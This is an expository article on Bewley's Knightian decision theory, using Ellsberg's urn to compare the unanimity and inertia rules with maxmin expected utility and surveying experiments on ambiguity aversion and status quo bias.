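# Bewley's Knightian decision theory and the Ellsberg paradox

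## Ellsberg's urn and why no single probability explains the usual choices

Knightian decision theory describes how to choose when the evidence does not determine the probabilities. The economist Truman Bewley set it out in a 1986 discussion paper, which was published in a journal in 2002. Bewley's agent works with several probability distributions at once, prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them, and otherwise stays with the status quo. The standard test case for theories of this kind comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which describes simple bets on which many careful people make choices that no single probability distribution can explain.

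A state is one way the world might turn out, such as the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. A bet assigns a payoff to each state. A prior is a probability distribution that the agent holds over the states before learning the outcome. A bet's expected utility under a prior is the utility of its payoff in each state multiplied by that state's probability, summed over all states.

The statistician Leonard Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that a rational agent acts as if it had exactly one prior. He derived this from postulates about preferences between bets, proving that anyone who obeys them chooses as though maximising expected utility under a single prior. An observer can recover the prior from the choices, because a person who would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize must think red more likely.

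Two of the postulates matter here. The first includes completeness, which means that of any two bets, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The other is the sure-thing principle. If two bets pay the same amount in some state, the size of that shared payoff must not affect which bet the agent prefers, because the choice makes no difference if the state occurs and the shared payoff is irrelevant if it does not. Moscati and Zappia (2024) stress in *Between Worlds* that Savage offered the postulates as maxims that people would want to follow on reflection. A violation would therefore be an objection to them only if it was deliberate rather than careless.

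### The urn

Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the bettor does not know. Someone draws one ball at random. Ellsberg imagined a prize of $100, but $90 makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose also that utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. A ticket that wins on *n* of the 90 balls then has an expected value of *n*/90 × $90 = $*n*.

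Finally, suppose the agent considers any number of black balls from 20 to 40 plausible. Each number gives a different prior. Together these form the agent's set of priors, which contains all the distributions it considers plausible when the evidence does not single one out.

| Ticket | Red ball (30) | Black ball (20 to 40) | Yellow ball (the rest of the 60) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
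| Red | $90 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Black | $0 | $90 | $0 | $20 to $40 |
| Black-or-yellow | $0 | $90 | $90 | $60 |
| Red-or-yellow | $90 | $0 | $90 | $50 to $70 |

The urn's description by itself allows anything from 0 to 60 black balls. With that full range, the value of the black ticket widens to between $0 and $60, and that of the red-or-yellow ticket to between $30 and $90. The verdicts stay the same, since $30 still lies inside the first range and $60 inside the second.

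Between red and black, most people take red. Between black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow, most take black-or-yellow. Now let *b* be the number of black balls that an agent with a single prior expects:

- Red over black requires 30 > *b*.
- Black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow requires 60 > 30 + (60 − *b*), which means *b* > 30.

For a single probability to explain the usual choices, black would have to be both less likely and more likely than red. Spreading probabilities over the possible contents of the urn does not help, because they average out to one expected number of black balls. An agent who thinks every number from 20 to 40 equally likely expects 30 black balls and should be indifferent within both pairs. Risk aversion does not explain the choices either. Every ticket pays either $90 or nothing, so anyone who likes money and has a single prior takes the ticket with the better chance,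 whatever the shape of their utility curve.

The table also shows where the choices violate the sure-thing principle. The red and black tickets both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that shared payoff to $90 turns the red ticket into red-or-yellow and the black ticket into black-or-yellow. Under the principle, this change should not affect the ranking, but most people prefer red in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second. A smaller group prefers black in the first pair and red-or-yellow in the second, which violates the principle in the other direction.

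Ellsberg also gave a version with two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn. If these choices reflect judgements of probability, red and black must each have a probability below one half in the unknown urn. This is impossible, because the two probabilities must sum to one. The preference for the known urn weakened but did not disappear when people imagined that a small sample from the unknown urn had come out half red and half black. Many also preferred the known urn when it gave them only a 49 per cent chance of winning.

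### Ellsberg's defence

Ellsberg argued that these bets differ in the quality of the information about their odds. He called this ambiguity, a term that now usually means uncertainty with unknown probabilities. People commonly prefer bets with known odds to similar bets with unknown odds. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and no single prior can explain it.

The rules theorists proposed at the time for choice under complete ignorance did not explain the common pattern. One ranks options by their worst payoff, but all four tickets have the same worst payoff, $0, and the same best payoff. Ellsberg's rule uses the worst *expected* payoff across the distributions a person finds reasonable. It takes a weighted average of that figure and the expected payoff under the person's best estimate, with more weight on the estimate when the person is more confident in it. Suppose the best estimate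 is 30 black balls and its weight is one quarter. The black ticket then scores ¼ × 30 + ¾ × 20 = 22.5 against 30 for red, and red-or-yellow scores ¼ × 60 + ¾ × 50 = 52.5 against 60 for black-or-yellow, which matches the common pattern. With no weight on the estimate, the rule becomes maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later derived from axioms.

Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that his rule counts the bad cases twice, since the best estimate already includes them at their proper weight. He gave a practical reply. When a person cannot choose confidently among the distributions, the rule leads to options whose value depends little on which distribution is right and which are only slightly worse under the best estimate. He added that the rule would often favour present practice over innovation, because the odds of familiar activities are better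 known. In Bewley's theory, attachment to the status quo is a separate assumption.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put the bets to colleagues, many of them leading decision theorists, and gave them time to reconsider. Some, such as Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, kept to the postulates. Others violated them and still wanted to after thinking it over. Ellsberg counted Savage himself in this group. Ellsberg thought such people could not be dismissed as irrational and added, "I am included among them." A few eminent violators cannot show that the pattern is rational, but they challenge Savage's position because he had based the postulates on what people accept after reflection.

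### The reply that the pattern is a mistake

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, admitted that the common choices tempted him but argued that one should resist them. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call his argument the standard one. It compares two plans that depend on the toss of a fair coin. Plan A gives the red ticket on heads and the black-or-yellow ticket on tails. Plan B gives the black ticket on heads and the red-or-yellow ticket on tails. Someone with the common preferences likes plan A's ticket better whichever way the coin lands, and so presumably prefers plan A. But if the ball is red, plan A wins on heads and plan B wins on tails. If it is black, the reverse is true, and if it is yellow, both plans win on tails. Whatever the colour, each plan gives an even chance of $90, worth $45, so there is no reason to prefer either plan.

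The weak point is the word "presumably", because the step from the tickets to the plans relies on independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option does not change their ranking. A defender of the common choices can answer that mixing does change something here. The black ticket alone is exposed to the unknown proportion, but the coin toss combines it with red-or-yellow, whose value falls by a dollar for every dollar that the black ticket gains, so the exposure cancels out. Raiffa's argument therefore shows that an ambiguity-averse person has to give up independence, and it persuades only those who already find independence more compelling than the preference for known odds. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) instead criticize ambiguity attitudes by looking at choices over time. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, they argue that such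 agents will give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free.

Confusion contributes to the usual choices but does not fully explain them. If it did, the pattern should fade as people understand the problem better. *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024) found that subjects' understanding was incomplete, but further clarification moved their choices closer to what models of ambiguity aversion predict. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti compared subjects of differing sophistication and found that the aversion persisted. Complexity explained part of it, but only for the less sophisticated subjects.

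### How common the pattern is

Machina and Siniscalchi report that experimenters have confirmed Ellsberg's conjecture many times since the 1960s, with actuaries, executives and business owners as well as students. In one series they describe, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson (1979) varied the share of red balls from 20 to 50 per cent. Violations of the sure-thing principle were most frequent at 33 per cent, where the odds give the least reason to choose between red and black. The aversion to unknown odds drops substantially when people price each bet separately instead of comparing the two side by side.

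Ambiguity aversion also depends on the kind of bet. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, replicated the aversion for gains of moderate likelihood but not for losses or unlikely gains. Ellsberg had expected something similar. If an urn holds ten colours and a ticket wins on only one of them, people can hope that the unknown urn gives much better odds than one in ten, and he thought a significant number would choose it.

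Recent work suggests that people are more divided than the phrase "most people" implies. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly split a budget among three assets, each paying out in a different state. As in the urn, one state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown way. A model with ambiguity attitudes fitted 42.9 per cent of the subjects better, and a single prior with equal probabilities fitted 44.8 per cent better. Ambiguity aversion was mild on average. Overall, the choices were as consistent with expected utility as those in a matching experiment with known probabilities. Because the subjects divided budgets rather than bet on a colour, the results do not overturn the older counts, but they make it hard to treat ambiguity aversion as a general human trait.

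Two other findings make it less clear what people are avoiding. In the usual experiment somebody else knows what is in the urn, and it is sensible to be wary of betting against someone better informed. When Chen and Schonger, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, removed that asymmetry but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. By contrast, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, found that 55 per cent of a representative US sample of 708 people preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had the larger chance of winning. No weighing of plausible priors can justify that choice, because every prior favours the ambiguous bet. Some of what experimenters record as ambiguity aversion may therefore be suspicion of the better informed, and some may be a dislike of unknown odds too strong for any theory built on sets of priors to explain.

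### What Knight meant

The word "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguished risk, which can be measured, from uncertainty that cannot. In current usage, the decision maker knows the probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. The red ticket therefore involves risk, and the black ticket involves uncertainty.

Scholars dispute whether Knight thought that people act differently under risk and under uncertainty. Machina and Siniscalchi side with Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell, who argued in 1987 that Knight's distinction concerned only whether objective probabilities exist, through calculation or from statistics. Knight held that people form a probability estimate and act on it even when no objective probability exists. He saw "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty" for a one-off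 event. The distinction mattered to him because firms can insure against risk, which leaves uncertainty as the source of profit. Knight had also considered a man who does not know how many balls of each colour an urn contains, and concluded that the man must treat the chances as equal in a wager. Ellsberg, who came across the passage late, observed that his own respondents contradicted it.

Ellsberg also quoted Knight's remark that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself, which is close to Ellsberg's own notion of ambiguity. But Knight's explicit statements about single bets fit Savage better than Bewley, so "Knightian uncertainty" is best read as a name for the later idea.

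John Maynard Keynes has a better claim to be its source. In *A Treatise on Probability*, also from 1921, Keynes held that some probabilities cannot be compared. A person setting out for a walk, for example, may be unable to call rain more likely than not, less likely, or equally likely. Moscati and Zappia recount that Ellsberg took up this idea in his 1962 doctoral thesis, where he represented indefinite opinions by intervals of probability, which order events only partially because they can overlap. An agent who believes that the urn holds exactly 30 red balls and anywhere from 20 to 40 black ones cannot call either colour more likely, nor the two equally likely.

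## Bewley's theory and its verdict on the urn

Someone with such indefinite opinions still has to respond to the offer of a ticket. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, proposed a theory for such a person that changes Savage's in two ways. It drops completeness, so the agent's preferences can leave some pairs of options unranked. It also adds an inertia rule, which favours the status quo when the options are unranked. Much of what the theory implies about Ellsberg's urn depends on this rule.

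### The unanimity rule

Bewley started from a version of Savage's theory that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. In their framework, an option can pay out a lottery with known odds in each state, so mixing two options has a clear meaning. An even mixture of the red and black tickets gives a 50 per cent chance of $90 if the ball is red or black, and nothing if it is yellow. The axioms require preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous (slight changes in a mixture cannot abruptly reverse a ranking) and to satisfy independence. They also require monotonicity (an option at least as good in every state is at least as good overall). An agent who satisfies all the axioms maximises expected utility under a single prior.

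Without completeness, the remaining axioms lead to a set of priors. Let Π be that set, π(*s*) the probability that a prior π assigns to state *s*, and *u* the utility of a payoff. The agent prefers option *f* to option *g* if and only if

Σ π(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ π(*s*) *u*(*g*(*s*)) for every prior π in Π,

where the sums run over all states. This is the unanimity rule. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), who apply it to trade under uncertainty in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, note that complete preferences reduce the set to a single prior, which gives back ordinary expected utility.

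The priors can be derived geometrically. Under independence, the ranking of two options depends only on the difference between their utilities in each state. For red against black, the difference is +90 if the ball is red, −90 if it is black and 0 if it is yellow. The differences that make the first option at least as good as the second form a set, and adding two members or multiplying one by a positive number gives another member. Given continuity, linear tests can describe any set of this shape. Each test multiplies the difference in every state by a weight and requires the total to be at least zero. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative, and scaling them to sum to one turns them into a prior. If preferences were complete, every difference or its reverse would have to pass all the tests, which is possible only if there is a single test.

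Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, proved the result for any number of states. The axioms hold exactly when some closed, convex set of priors and some non-constant utility function represent the preferences. The set is unique, so the agent's preferences determine it, as they determine the single prior in Savage's theory. "Convex" means the set contains every average of its members. In the urn, it therefore includes priors under which the expected number of black balls is, say, 27.5. These additional priors change none of the verdicts. An option that is better with 20 black balls and with 40 is also better with any number in between, so only the two extremes need checking.

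The theorem still assumes completeness for options whose payoff is the same in every state, so the agent can always rank outcomes. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, measure the incompleteness of beliefs and of tastes separately, and only the beliefs of Bewley's agent are incomplete. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018) explain in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* that the size of the set of priors therefore measures both how much ambiguity the agent perceives and how incomplete its preferences are. If the agent learned that the urn held at least 31 black balls, the set would shrink and the agent would prefer black to red.

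The agent compares options prior by prior, so it can rank two options even when their ranges of value overlap. A black ticket with a dollar bill attached is worth $21 to $41, and a plain black ticket $20 to $40. Bewley's agent prefers the first because it is worth a dollar more whatever the urn contains. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study a more cautious rule, which cannot rank these two tickets because it requires the worst case of one option to beat the best case of the other.

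Bewley's own version requires a strict inequality under every prior. Many later versions start from weak preference, where *f* is at least as good as *g* if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior. Gilboa and colleagues point out that *f* is then strictly preferred if its expected utility is higher under some priors and no lower under the rest. The two approaches differ only when the options have equal expected utility under some prior. For example, the black ticket and $20 in cash are worth the same if there are 20 black balls, and the ticket is worth more otherwise. The agent prefers the ticket in the versions based on weak preference, but not in Bewley's.

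A sharply bounded set of priors is an idealisation, since few people would find 20 black balls plausible but 19 implausible. In 2015, José Heleno Faro proposed a generalisation that lets priors count to different degrees. However, according to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), such preferences satisfy either transitivity or independence only when they reduce to Bewley's.

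### Unranked does not mean equally good

A yellow ticket pays $90 if the ball is yellow. With *b* black balls in the urn, the black ticket is worth $*b* and the yellow ticket $(60 − *b*). The black ticket is worth $20 less than the yellow ticket at one extreme and $20 more at the other, so the agent prefers neither.

Adding $1 to the black ticket tests whether the agent is indifferent between it and the yellow ticket. An indifferent agent would then prefer black. But with the extra dollar, the black ticket is worth $21 against yellow's $40 if there are 20 black balls, and $41 against $20 if there are 40, so the pair remains unranked until the bonus exceeds $20. By contrast, the red ticket and $30 in cash are equally good because they have the same value under every prior, so the agent would prefer whichever had an extra dollar added.

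This also shows that being unranked is not a kind of equality. The agent does not rank the plain black ticket against yellow, or yellow against black plus $1, yet prefers black plus $1 to plain black.

### Is it rational to have no preference?

Aumann (1962) had already developed a theory of this kind for lotteries with known odds, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, and doubted it even as a standard of rationality. Some choices are ones a person will never face, and others are too complex to judge confidently. Someone might prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery that gives coffee with probability 75 per cent and tea otherwise, and prefer the lottery if the odds are reversed, without being willing to name the odds at which the preference switches. In Bewley's theory, gaps in a person's preferences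 come from missing evidence about the odds, which makes the case for allowing them stronger. To rank red against black, a person has to adopt an opinion about the number of black balls that nothing in the description of the urn supports.

Gilboa and colleagues give a social version of this idea, calling a preference objectively rational if the decision maker could convince any reasonable person who shares her utility function that it is right. An expert advising a government on environmental policy, for example, may be able to defend only some comparisons this way. On this reading, the set of priors contains the views that the evidence does not rule out, and the unanimity rule selects the preferences that hold under all of them.

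They also state the main objection, which is that the person will make a decision anyway. A carefully reasoned but incomplete ranking may have little to do with what the person finally chooses, and those choices may not even be transitive. The objection shows that the unanimity rule is not a full theory of choice, but not that the person has a hidden preference in every case, because someone who has to take a ticket can take one without thinking it better.

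The rule needs a way to get from incomplete preferences to action. Gilboa and colleagues compare criminal and civil law. A criminal court convicts only if the proof is beyond reasonable doubt, and otherwise defaults to "not guilty". A civil court has no obvious default and must find for one side even when the case is close. Bewley's inertia rule works like the criminal court's default.

### The inertia rule

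Bewley assumes that there is a status quo and that the agent accepts an alternative only if the agent prefers it to the status quo. According to a published review of the journal version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), the paper's central problem is to make this assumption precise and defend its rationality, and Bewley presents three versions of it.

The restatement by Echenique and colleagues covers the simplest case, with one default and one alternative. The agent switches if it prefers the alternative and keeps the default if the two are unranked. This rule settles every choice of that form, but not a choice among several alternatives that are all preferred to the default and unranked against each other.

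Inertia does not follow from incompleteness. An agent could accept the unanimity rule and toss a coin whenever two options were unranked. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, derives a connection in the other direction. He starts with an agent who has a complete ranking for each possible status quo, and another for choices without one. His key axiom is that if the agent finds an option at least as good as a rival when the option is not the status quo, the agent strictly prefers the option when it is. Together with versions of the standard axioms, this implies that the agent acts as if it had a set of priors and gave up the status quo only for something better under all of them. Ortoleva thus derives incomplete preferences from attachment to the status quo, whereas Bewley assumes the two separately.

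Ortoleva's agent also has a rule for the cases that inertia doesn't settle. The agent combines each option's expected utilities under the various priors into a single score, which rises when any of those utilities rises, and picks the option with the highest score.

Ortoleva suggests that people stick with the status quo because it is the obvious fallback when options are hard to compare, and because they worry less about making a mistake with something familiar. These reasons explain the behaviour better than they justify it. A more direct defence is that inertia can protect an agent with incomplete preferences from losses over a series of choices.

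### What the agent does with Ellsberg's tickets

The unanimity rule alone does not rank the two tickets in either of Ellsberg's pairs. In each pair, the known value of one ticket lies inside the other's range of values, so which ticket is better depends on the prior.

The common choices therefore cannot both be strict preferences in Bewley's sense. One preference requires fewer than 30 black balls under every prior in the set, and the other requires more, which is the same conflict that rules out a single prior. Enlarging or shrinking the set does not remove it. The two pairs of tickets differ only in what both tickets pay on yellow, and since Bewley keeps independence, the agent must rank both pairs the same way or leave both unranked.

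This also answers Raiffa's argument. His two coin-toss plans are each worth $45 under every prior, so Bewley's agent is indifferent between them, as Raiffa says it should be. There is no conflict, because the agent has no preference between the individual tickets that would imply a preference between the plans.

The agent's choice also depends on the status quo. In Ellsberg's question, people pick a ticket without paying for it, and the status quo is having no ticket. Every ticket is worth at least $20 under every prior, so the agent prefers any of them to nothing, but inertia doesn't favour red over black. In Lopomo and colleagues' terms, both tickets are maximal (the agent prefers no other available option to them), but neither is optimal (at least as good as every other option).

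The agent may therefore pick red from the first pair and black-or-yellow from the second, as most people do. It may also make the reverse choices, or choose red and red-or-yellow, or black and black-or-yellow. The theory permits the Ellsberg pattern but does not predict it or explain why it should be more common than the reverse. Ortoleva's extra scoring rule could explain this. If the score is expected utility under a single prior, the pattern is impossible as a pair of strict preferences, for the reason Ellsberg gave. If the score is the lowest expected utility over a smaller set of priors, such as those with 25 to 35 black balls, the pattern follows, because black scores 25 against 30 for red, and red-or-yellow scores 55 against 60 for black-or-yellow, but the explanation then comes from maxmin expected utility.

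The free choice also shows why the extreme priors in the set matter. Suppose the agent considers every number of black balls from 0 to 60 possible. If there are no black balls, the black ticket is worthless, so Bewley's strict inequality fails. The agent would have no preference between a free black ticket and nothing, so under the inertia rule it would turn the ticket down. Bewley's original theorem avoids this odd result because it uses only priors that give every state a positive probability. The version with weak preference also avoids it.

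The pattern appears when the tickets cost money. Suppose the agent has no ticket and can buy red or black for $25. Red is worth $30 under every prior, so the agent buys it. Black ranges from an expected loss of $5 to an expected gain of $15, depending on the prior, so the agent prefers to keep its money. If black-or-yellow and red-or-yellow cost $55 each, the agent buys the first, which has an expected gain of $5 under every prior. It refuses the second, which again ranges from an expected loss of $5 to an expected gain of $15. The agent buys the tickets that most people choose because it compares each ticket with cash, although it still has no preference between red and black or between the other two.

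This result depends on the prices. If red and black cost $15 each, both are worth buying and the agent is free to choose either, as when they cost nothing. At $35 each, it buys neither. The pattern appears only if each ticket in the first pair costs at least $20 but less than $30, and each ticket in the second costs at least $50 but less than $60. Since Ellsberg did not charge for his tickets, the derivation explains his results only if people treat a choice between free tickets as though they were giving something up.

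Ownership can reverse the pattern. An agent that holds the black ticket and can exchange it for red will keep it, because red is worse if there are more than 30 black balls. It exchanges only if the other party adds more than $10, which makes red the better option even with 40 black balls. An agent that holds red also refuses to exchange it for black, and one that holds red-or-yellow refuses black-or-yellow. The same set of priors therefore leads one agent to buy red and refuse black, and another to keep black and red-or-yellow. Someone who saw only the second agent's choices would conclude that it liked ambiguity. Ortoleva notes that real people also tend to keep ambiguous bets that an experimenter has given them.

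### Buying and selling prices

The last two cases are examples of a general gap between the agent's buying and selling prices. The agent buys a ticket only if it expects a gain under every prior, so the price must be below the ticket's lowest expected value. It sells a ticket it owns only if it expects to do better with the cash under every prior, so the price must be above the ticket's highest expected value.

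| Ticket | The agent buys below | The agent sells above |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $20 | $40 |
| Black-or-yellow | $60 | $60 |
| Red-or-yellow | $50 | $70 |

Between $20 and $40, the agent neither buys nor sells a black ticket. The gap is as wide as the agent's uncertainty about the number of black balls, and with a single prior it would vanish. The theory can be tested on prices, because it predicts that people will offer less for black than for red when buying but demand more for black than for red when selling. Ambiguity aversion should therefore be clear in buying prices, whereas the theory only permits it when people choose between two free tickets. Experiments have found that the aversion weakens when people price bets one at a time, which counts against the theory, at least where the prices are buying prices.

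An agent with complete preferences can also decline to trade over a range of prices, so such a range does not by itself show that preferences are incomplete. Mukerji and Tallon demonstrate this in *Ellsberg's 2-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity*, using Ellsberg's two urns. They assume that the agent makes the common choices, treats the odds of the 50–50 urn as known and is not risk-seeking about them. Suppose a contract pays $45 if the ball from the unknown urn is red and costs the holder $45 if it is black. Buying the contract is a bet on red, and selling it is a bet on black. The agent likes each bet less than the same bet on the 50–50 urn, which it values at zero or less. It therefore prefers not to trade at a price of zero and, by continuity, at prices slightly above or below zero.

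Mukerji and Tallon add that some preferences produce a similar range without ambiguity, because the person dislikes even very small risks. Their agent refuses to trade because it thinks trading is the worse option. Bewley's agent, offered a black ticket for $30, does not think buying is worse than keeping the money, and without the inertia rule it could just as well buy.

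## Maxmin expected utility compared, and the experiments that separate the two

Maxmin expected utility starts from the same set of priors as Bewley's theory but ranks every pair of options. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms in 1989. The value of an option *f* is its lowest expected utility over the set of priors,

V(*f*) = min { Σ π(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) : π in Π },

and the agent prefers the option with the higher value.

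The red ticket is worth $30. The black ticket is worth $20, its value if there are only 20 black balls. The black-or-yellow ticket is worth $60, and the red-or-yellow ticket is worth $50, its value if there are 40 black balls. The agent therefore strictly prefers red in the first pair and black-or-yellow in the second, which is the common Ellsberg pattern. It can hold both preferences because it values each ambiguous ticket using the worst prior for that ticket, and this prior is different for the two tickets.

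A maxmin agent that owns the black ticket would pay up to $10 to swap it for red, whereas Bewley's agent would refuse the swap even for free. The maxmin agent values a black ticket at $20 whether or not it owns one, so it buys at any price below $20 and sells at any price above $20. Bewley's agent sells one it owns only for more than $40. The maxmin agent asks for more than $40 only if it has to issue the ticket itself, promising to pay $90 if a black ball is drawn, because its worst case is then 40 black balls.

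### What each theory gives up

Both theories assume transitivity, continuity and monotonicity. Bewley drops completeness and keeps independence. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep completeness and weaken independence to certainty-independence, under which mixing two options with a third must preserve their ranking only when the third pays the same in every state. They also add uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

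The urn shows how the weaker axiom allows a ranking to reverse when both bets are mixed with a third, uncertain bet. Maxmin values a red ticket at $30 and a black ticket at $20. An even mixture of each with $30 in cash is worth $30 for red and $25 for black, so the ranking survives. An even mixture of each with a yellow ticket reverses it. Red and yellow together give a 50 per cent chance of $90 if the ball is either colour, which is half of a red-or-yellow ticket and is worth $25. Black and yellow make half of a black-or-yellow ticket, which is worth $30. Ellsberg's second pair is his first pair mixed with a yellow ticket, at double the stakes.

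A fair coin flip between the black and yellow tickets also separates the theories. With *b* black balls, the coin flip is worth ½*b* + ½(60 − *b*) = $30, whatever *b* is. The maxmin agent values each ticket at $20, so it is indifferent between them and strictly prefers the coin flip to either. Bewley's agent cannot rank the coin flip against either ticket, because each ticket may be worth anything from $20 to $40.

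Gilboa and colleagues defend the weaker axiom by considering why someone might be indifferent between two bets. Someone with no information about two states may call bets on them equivalent only because a decision was needed and the bets looked symmetrical. It would be odd to draw further conclusions from such indifference, especially when one mixture removes the uncertainty and another leaves it in place. Mixing with a sure payoff only changes the scale on which the person measures both options, so even an arbitrary ranking should not change.

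An agent with several priors can also keep completeness and independence if it gives up transitivity. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) studies a family of rules that satisfy independence, including Bewley's. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper proposed another member in 2011, under which one option is at least as good as another if at least one prior in the set supports it. The prior with 40 black balls then makes black at least as good as yellow, and the prior with 20 makes yellow at least as good as black plus $1. But no prior makes black at least as good as black plus $1, so transitivity fails. Maxmin is not in the family because it does not satisfy full independence.

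### Joining the two rules

Gilboa and Schmeidler later worked with Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci on a model in which one person uses both rules. The person has an incomplete preference that satisfies Bewley's axioms, in the version based on weak preference, and a complete one that guides action. If the complete preference satisfies the maxmin axioms, each preference has its own set of priors, and nothing so far relates the two sets. Two further axioms make them identical:

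- **Consistency:** if *f* is at least as good as *g* in the incomplete preference, it is also at least as good in the complete one.
- **Caution:** if *f* pays the same in every state, and *g* is not at least as good as *f* in the incomplete preference, then *f* is at least as good as *g* in the complete one.

The theorem does not need uncertainty aversion as a separate assumption, because the other assumptions imply it. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes the result as a way to complete a Bewley preference with a maxmin one.

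When the agent chooses between the black ticket and up to $20 in cash, the ticket is at least as good as the cash under every prior, so by Consistency the agent is willing to take the ticket. Above $20, the cash is better under some prior, so by Caution the agent takes the cash. The black ticket is therefore worth exactly $20. The red ticket is worth $30 under every prior, so the agent ranks red above black. Likewise, black-or-yellow is worth $60, while red-or-yellow is worth only $50.

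Gilboa and colleagues call the incomplete preference objectively rational, meaning that the person could defend it to others, and the complete one subjectively rational, meaning that others could not convince her that it is wrong. They compare the two to classical statistics, which often leaves a hypothesis neither accepted nor rejected, and Bayesian statistics, which always gives an answer but needs a subjective prior. On this reading, the preference for red over black is subjectively rational but not objectively so. An observer who sees only the person's final choices can distinguish the two kinds, because a ranking is objectively rational exactly when it still holds after both options are mixed with any third option. The ranking of red over black fails this test when the third option is the yellow ticket.

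Caution is the more disputable of the two axioms. Gilboa and colleagues regard Consistency as nearly part of the definition of the two preferences, but offer Caution only as one example, and an extreme one, of how to complete the ranking. If Caution is dropped and the other maxmin axioms are kept, including uncertainty aversion, the agent may take the minimum over a smaller set of priors, or pick one prior from the set and maximise expected utility. The unanimity rule therefore does not lead to maxmin without a further assumption about the agent's attitude to ambiguity.

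When the unanimity rule leaves a choice open, maxmin expected utility selects the option with a known value, while Bewley's inertia assumption selects the one the agent already has. For someone deciding whether to buy a ticket for an ambiguous bet, cash is both, so the theories make the same prediction. Their predictions differ when the agent already owns something ambiguous or has no status quo.

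| Situation | Bewley's agent | Maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Has cash, can buy black for $25 | Keeps the cash | Keeps the cash |
| Owns black, can sell it for $30 | Keeps black | Sells |
| Owns black, can swap it for red | Keeps black | Swaps |
| Chooses between free red and black tickets | Has no preference | Takes red |
| Chooses between a free black ticket and the coin flip | Has no preference | Takes the coin flip |

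### Experiments on inertia

Roca, Hogarth and Maule (2006), in *Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias*, tested whether people who own an ambiguous bet will swap it for a known one. One urn held 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. The prize for guessing the colour was an imaginary £10. Of 72 students who simply chose an urn, 28 (39 per cent) took the unknown one. Of another 41 who were given a ticket for the unknown urn and could exchange it, 24 (59 per cent) kept the ticket. In a third group, students also picked their winning colour before they heard about the exchange, and 50 of 67 (75 per cent) kept the ticket.

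The students without a ticket behaved as maxmin predicts, while most owners behaved as inertia predicts. Ortoleva's version of Bewley's theory can accommodate both if it uses maxmin to settle choices without a status quo. But no version of the theory explains why picking a colour should matter, since the choice gives the owner no information about the urn. Roca and colleagues suggest that the reason is anticipated regret, because people who have named a colour can more easily imagine giving up a winning ticket.

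The effect was weaker when some of the students played for real money. In a second experiment, 78 students faced an ambiguous urn with the same structure as Ellsberg's, 30 red balls and 60 of two other colours, and a known urn with 30 of each colour. In the first round of choices, students without a ticket chose the ambiguous bet 43 per cent of the time. Students who had picked an ambiguous bet from a list of three kept it 71 per cent of the time, while those given a ticket by the experimenter kept it 52 per cent of the time, not significantly more than the 43 per cent for students without one. For the bet that paid the same prize on red and one other colour, like the red-or-yellow ticket, being given a ticket made almost no difference (44 per cent against 42). A third experiment, which presented the bets as investments, gave a similar result. Inertia should not depend on how people came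 to own a bet, so these results support it only in part.

Loss aversion could also make owners keep what they have. Maltz and Romagnoli (2015), in *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, separated it from Bewley's explanation by varying whether the endowment, the alternative or both were ambiguous. Their 143 subjects first chose between a bet paying $10 or $4, depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag, and each of 15 alternatives. They then received that bet and were offered the chance to switch to each of the same 15 alternatives. Bags with known contents held 50 chips of each colour. The experimenters filled the other bags after the choices, using the decimals of stock market indices, so that nobody could know or manipulate their contents.

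| Endowment | Alternative | Increase in choices of the endowment once owned | Bewley predicts a bias | Loss aversion predicts a bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 4 points (not significant) | No | Yes |
| Known | Ambiguous | 12 points | Yes | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Known | 10 points | Yes | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Ambiguous | 1 point (not significant) | Yes | Yes |

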